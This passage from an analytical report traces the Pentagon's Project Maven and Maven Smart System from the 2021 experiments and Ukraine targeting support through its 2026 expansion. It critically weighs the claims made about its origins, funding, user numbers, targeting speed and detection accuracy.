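Maven also reached senior commanders outside the corps through US Northern Command (NORTHCOM), which is responsible for defending North America and was running a parallel series called the Global Information Dominance Experiments. In March 2021 NORTHCOM tested three AI decision aids, Cosmos, Lattice and Gaia, in a scenario against two major powers. Project Maven was a partner in the next round, which brought in decision-makers from every combatant command, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Vantage Supports Global Information Dominance Experiment 3*. The experiments focused on moving forces around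 the world, whereas Scarlet Dragon started with a single target and a launcher.

### Kabul and Ukraine

Manson reports that Maven had a role in the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, but few details are public. She told Bateman that Ukraine was "the moment that it gets used operationally", which suggests that role was small.

Two other episodes are easy to confuse with it. During the withdrawal, a US drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians, but Kraus writes that US forces made the strike without Maven. A Maven team member later claimed that the victims would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the project. That claim is very speculative, since correctly labeling a car and a man does not show whether the man is an attacker. After the evacuation, the XVIII Airborne Corps built a tool to predict how long inspections would hold up departing units, according to its *Dragon Innovation*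 (2021). The tool used Palantir software, but on a separate Army platform.

The evidence from Ukraine is much stronger. When Russia invaded in February 2022, part of the corps deployed to Europe within 48 hours and helped US European Command set up a targeting cell. The models performed poorly at first because their developers had not trained them for Ukraine's snow or tanks. The team collected more satellite images, including some of the long Russian column heading for Kyiv, and pressed Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to retrain the models overnight.

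By May the corps was regularly sending the Ukrainians what it called "points of interest". Officials avoided the word "target" because they did not want to imply that the United States was fighting Russia directly. Packages often included an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location. American HIMARS launchers then made it easier for Ukraine to hit what Maven had detected. On some days the corps passed on 70 points, and its record was 267 in one day, or about one every five minutes.

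These counts cover only what the Americans sent, not how many points were correct or how many the Ukrainians struck. They also do not separate the AI's contribution from that of the analysts and the satellites. Manson told Hendrix that the system still wasn't good enough in Ukraine, but was helpful enough for its supporters to make their case inside the US military.

The system also took in social media, so it could register a missile explosion that someone had filmed and posted with a location. The Americans also analyzed the mood of local posts to judge whether people in an area were losing the will to fight and where support would do the most good. Maven's first object detectors could not address strategic questions like these.

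The war probably disrupted the exercises. The corps had planned Scarlet Dragon V for late February and early March 2022, when the invasion began. It had meant to hold an exercise roughly every 90 days, but the sixth did not start until January 23, 2023, according to the U.S. Army's *Data-centric exercise showcases joint capabilities, lethality*.

### Who built it, and when it got its name

Accounts of the Maven Smart System's origin differ. Manson writes that Cukor conceived it and persuaded Palantir to build it, while C4ISRNET writes that the corps "developed" it over at least 10 rounds of experiments. Cukor's supporters and the corps' each have a reason to favor their own version. Manson spoke to Cukor every Friday for a year, and CSET worked with the corps.

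The chronology supports crediting Cukor's team with the original platform. Palantir and other companies were working on prototypes from 2018, about two years before the corps' first exercise. In October 2021, Wasserbly and Defense One both described Scarlet Dragon as using software that came from Project Maven. These reports are especially useful because the system was not yet well known enough for people to dispute who created it.

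But the corps turned the platform into a working tool for artillery. Its soldiers supplied the procedures the software follows, and company engineers sat beside them during exercises to see what frustrated them. When a change in the weather made an algorithm less accurate, the soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. Probasco credits Cukor with "establishing" the system and the corps with developing it through exercises, which seems about right.

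Palantir deserves more of the credit than either account gives it. It resisted Cukor's first pitch because it insisted on handling the data analysis, not just making an attractive interface. Its existing data platform became the base of the system. Some people accused Cukor of favoring the company, which he denies. Manson understands that no accusation against him was upheld, but she thinks he always expected Palantir to win.

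A third account, the U.S. Army's *America's Contingency Corps leverages data to advance joint force readiness*, credits US Central Command with starting Scarlet Dragon, probably by mistake. The writer may have been thinking of Kurilla, who began the exercises at the corps and later led Central Command.

The name "Maven Smart System" seems to have become public only after the first exercises. Defense One, C4ISRNET, Breaking Defense and Wasserbly covered Scarlet Dragon in October 2021 without using it, and the XVIII Airborne Corps' newsletter that December did not use it either. By August 2024, Cogbill and Probasco were both using it as an established name. Later accounts that have the corps testing "the Maven Smart System" in 2020 apply the later name to software that may have had only some of the features described above.

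## 2022 to 2026: the division of Maven and the spread of the Smart System

In April 2022, while the XVIII Airborne Corps was using Maven's software to help Ukraine, the Pentagon proposed dividing the program. Vice Adm. Robert Sharp, then NGA's director, announced that his agency would take over Maven's geospatial AI, including the labeled data and the algorithms, C4ISRNET reported. The work suited NGA, which specializes in analyzing imagery and had supplied Maven with training data from the start.

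Maven now worked on captured documents, maritime intelligence and social media as well as drone video. Much of this added work fell outside NGA's job, and Federal News Network pointed out that week that it was unclear what would happen to it. NGA could probably have taken all of Maven if it had still been a drone-video program.

Officials gave a partial answer in September, which the trade news site DefenseScoop reported in *Amid a high-stakes transition, questions linger about Project Maven’s future management* (2022). CDAO would keep developing the non-geospatial work until other, unnamed organizations were ready to take it over by fiscal 2025. The under secretary of defense for intelligence and security, whose office had run Maven since 2017, would then oversee it. Shanahan, by then retired, worried that if the handover failed, people would see Maven as "another fantastic individual siloed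 project".

The handover was due on October 1, 2022, but Congress had passed a stopgap law instead of a full budget. Such laws generally prevent the Pentagon from starting new efforts, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon remains mum on Project Maven as transition is held up* (2022) explains. NGA dates its takeover to January 2023.

Under the new arrangement, CDAO paid for the Smart System's licenses and managed its text functions, while NGA did the geospatial work and produced the computer vision models, according to CSIS. This division made sense for the data but was awkward for the Smart System, which existed to combine the data. An officer who clicked on a detection saw the output of an NGA model in software that CDAO paid for. NGA must also have handled at least some of the system's administration and security approval, because the Pentagon later ordered it to give up those duties.

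The division also made Maven's funding harder to track. Maven received $230 million for fiscal 2021, and the Pentagon requested $247 million for 2022, so the deep cut officials had planned in 2019 still had not happened. No comparable figure for 2023 is public, because the intelligence agencies' detailed budgets are classified.

### Two programs of record

A program of record has its own line in the defense budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Two parts of Maven have been candidates for this status at different times, and they are easy to confuse.

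NGA's part, which covered the geospatial AI, came first. The agency designated "NGA Maven" a program of record effective November 7, 2023, after nine months of preparation, according to Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023).

On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Smart System a program of record as well, by the end of the fiscal year on September 30. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) quotes his memo. Feinberg also moved the system's administration and oversight from NGA to CDAO, which put most of the responsibility for the platform back in one office. NGA's own program seems to continue. Manson told DefenseScoop that she read the memo as changing nothing there "in theory", but that she intended to check.

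A 2024 Palantir press release could easily give the impression that the Smart System was already a program of record, because it described the NGA program of record as providing the cloud infrastructure, software and AI behind CDAO's command-and-control work. If the Smart System had already had that status, Feinberg would have had no reason to order the change.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met his deadline. Some of the experts DefenseScoop interviewed in April already spoke of the Smart System as a program of record. But in August a Pentagon official said the department was still evaluating "programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). On September 22, the site still described the change as an order. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced since then that the change is complete.

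The Pentagon requested more than $1.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to expand access to the Smart System, about six times its request for all of Maven in 2021. The new director, Col. Molly Solsbury, is probably the Melissa Solsbury who was the XVIII Airborne Corps' chief data officer during the early Scarlet Dragon exercises.

Probasco told DefenseScoop that the new status "wasn't necessary" in itself. She saw it mainly as a signal to the military services to organize training and maintenance. She thought the Smart System had grown so quickly because it had very little structure, and she doubted it would have grown as fast if it had become a program of record early on. That fits her earlier findings at the corps.

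### From five commands to a whole service

In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract for the Smart System. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that the contract would bring the software to thousands of users at the Joint Staff and five combatant commands: Central, European, Indo-Pacific, Northern and Transportation. A Palantir executive described this as the move from prototype to production. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. A ceiling is the most the government can spend under a contract, so neither figure shows what Palantir received.

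Central Command's version of the Smart System drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson's reporting, which CSIS cites. That is a lot of data integration, but it is poor evidence of sensor fusion. By March 2026, every combatant command was using the system, according to Manson's *Pentagon to push AI battlefield integration with focus on Maven*.

The text functions also grew. Officials say the system processes about 6 million pages a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Part of this work now uses large language models, which can answer questions about documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Claude models had powered these functions. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain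 risk. The designation requires contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products. It was unclear which models would replace it in the Smart System.

Access widened in the Marine Corps, for example. In September 2025, the service announced licenses for selected units, but only on the military's secret-level network (U.S. Marine Corps, *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps*, 2025). Vincent's *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026) reports that since October 1, 2026, authorized personnel throughout the service, including the reserves, have been able to get accounts on any network they are cleared to use.

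The Marine Corps calls the Smart System "government-owned, contractor-operated", but also "commercial software". The government owns the data, while Palantir supplies the underlying software, so switching to another company could be difficult. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that making the system the military's main command-and-control platform would lock the Pentagon into it for a decade.

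Allies have also bought the Maven Smart System. NATO acquired a version in 2025, and Poland has signed its own contract, Adamowski (2026) reported on November 30 in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*.

Published figures for the number of users conflict:

| Date | Users | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | More than 20,000 | Reported figure cited by CSIS |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 | James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official |
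| March 2026 | About 25,000 | Press reports |
| Around May 2026 | Roughly 80,000 | Estimate by CSIS |
| September 2026 | More than 100,000 | Mazol |

CSIS started from the May 2025 figure and applied Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months. That rate would give about 50,000 users in January 2026 and 127,000 in September, which is close to the figure Mazol gave, as reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The March figure does not fit this pattern. It may have been out of date or included only regular users.

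The number of accounts also doesn't measure how many people use Maven. The Marine Corps gave one of the few figures for actual use, reporting that about 5,500 Marines used the system in the month before an August 2026 training summit.

### One platform and the wider plan

Feinberg wants the Smart System to serve CJADC2, the Pentagon's plan to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the services and allies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, had found in *Defense Command and Control* (2025) that, six years into the effort, the services were pursuing projects "largely in isolation and without clear goals". GAO warned that this would probably deliver the capability much more slowly, if at all, and recommended a framework to guide investment and measure progress. According to CSIS's summary, GAO also criticized duplicated work, restrictive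 rules on sharing data, and a failure to spread the lessons of experiments.

The Smart System's spread addresses part of this criticism, because services that use the same platform are less isolated. But common software cannot show data that its owner refuses to share, and it doesn't define what CJADC2 is supposed to achieve. In August 2026, DefenseScoop's sources said the department had disclosed very little about progress beyond "fragmented deployments". A Pentagon official did not clarify how far the commands had been integrated or whether all of them could use the latest technology through the Smart System.

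### Fewer people, faster decisions

The best reason to think that joining the data helped is that staff now copy much less data between systems. Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, says the Smart System replaced "six, eight, ten" systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). That must save time, but how much is harder to establish, and the three figures that supporters could cite all have serious gaps.

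The first comes from Probasco's 2024 study. She writes that the XVIII Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the US cell for urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". She doesn't define performance or identify who measured it. The wording suggests that the larger number may include supporting staff, while the smaller one covers only the cell. The corps also relied on company engineers, data labelers and NGA. It was working against practice targets in exercises, and it had the benefit of two decades of other improvements in drones, satellites and communications. The Smart System could therefore have greatly reduced the staff needed, but by less than a hundredfold.

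In Manson's February 2024 feature for Bloomberg, a targeting officer at the corps estimated that he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. He was estimating his own work, and the figures include any targets he approved wrongly. Without Maven, he probably spent some of the extra 75 seconds searching through other systems, but he may have spent some of it checking the target.

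The third figure comes from the 2026 war with Iran. CSIS writes that the United States used the Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. That implies an earlier limit of about 100 a day. But the United States fired hundreds of cruise missiles in a single day at the start of the 2003 Iraq war, so the limit probably refers to how many new targets staff could process during a campaign. The first day of a planned war is a poor test of that, because staff can spend months preparing the target list beforehand.

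Later figures support this reading. Officials told Terrill's publication that Maven helped US forces hit more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, and Stanley said that they struck 13,000 in 38 days. If they hit about 1,000 on the first day, they averaged about 330 a day over the next three, close to the average of about 340 for the whole campaign. The initial surge therefore probably owed a lot to targets chosen in advance. The later rate also depended on aircraft, munitions and the number of targets left, as well as software. Stanley, whose office is responsible for the Smart System, has an interest in crediting it.

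An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of the tenfold gain from computer vision. This speedup can't be compared with the number of strikes without knowing which steps the official was timing.

### How often the software is right

CSIS also writes that the Smart System can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates to support this. A faster process can also make more mistakes in the same amount of time.

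The most useful public figures on Maven's accuracy come from Manson's Bloomberg feature, which reported that people at the XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks about 84 percent of the time, while Maven's algorithms did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. These figures describe software from early 2024 or before, so they don't measure the accuracy of the models in use in December 2026. They also leave out false alarms.

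People check Maven's detections and developers retrain its models, as its defenders can point out. But checking mostly helps with false detections, such as a box around a bush, because reviewers have nothing to check when the software misses a tank. Suppose the 60 percent figure means that the software finds 60 of 100 tanks, and that reviewers correctly confirm 84 percent of those. The combined process would then find about 50, fewer than people would find by looking at every image themselves. In snow it would find about 25 at most.

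But analysts cannot look at every image. If they had time for only a random tenth of the images, they would find about 8 of the 100 tanks, so even a mediocre model could help a great deal. How much it helps depends on what the analysts would do without it. A unit with a few good images of a small area might do better without the software, but one searching several states almost certainly would not.

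Retraining has a better record, as the work on Ukraine showed, but someone has to notice the problem first. A false box on the screen is easier to notice than a tank the software missed.

The models have very likely improved since 2024, though there is little public evidence of it. NGA lists "improving the accuracy of our models to meet or exceed human" performance among the ways it has helped the combatant commands. That could describe a result or an aim, and the agency gives no numbers. It has also started a pilot program to accredit computer vision models and planned to spend more than $700 million on labeling data. These are sensible responses to unreliable models, but they do not show how reliable the models have become.

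In February 2026, the Department of War's Office of Inspector General issued its *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*. The evaluation is classified and has no redacted version. Its only recommendation is also classified, and the government's oversight website lists it as open.
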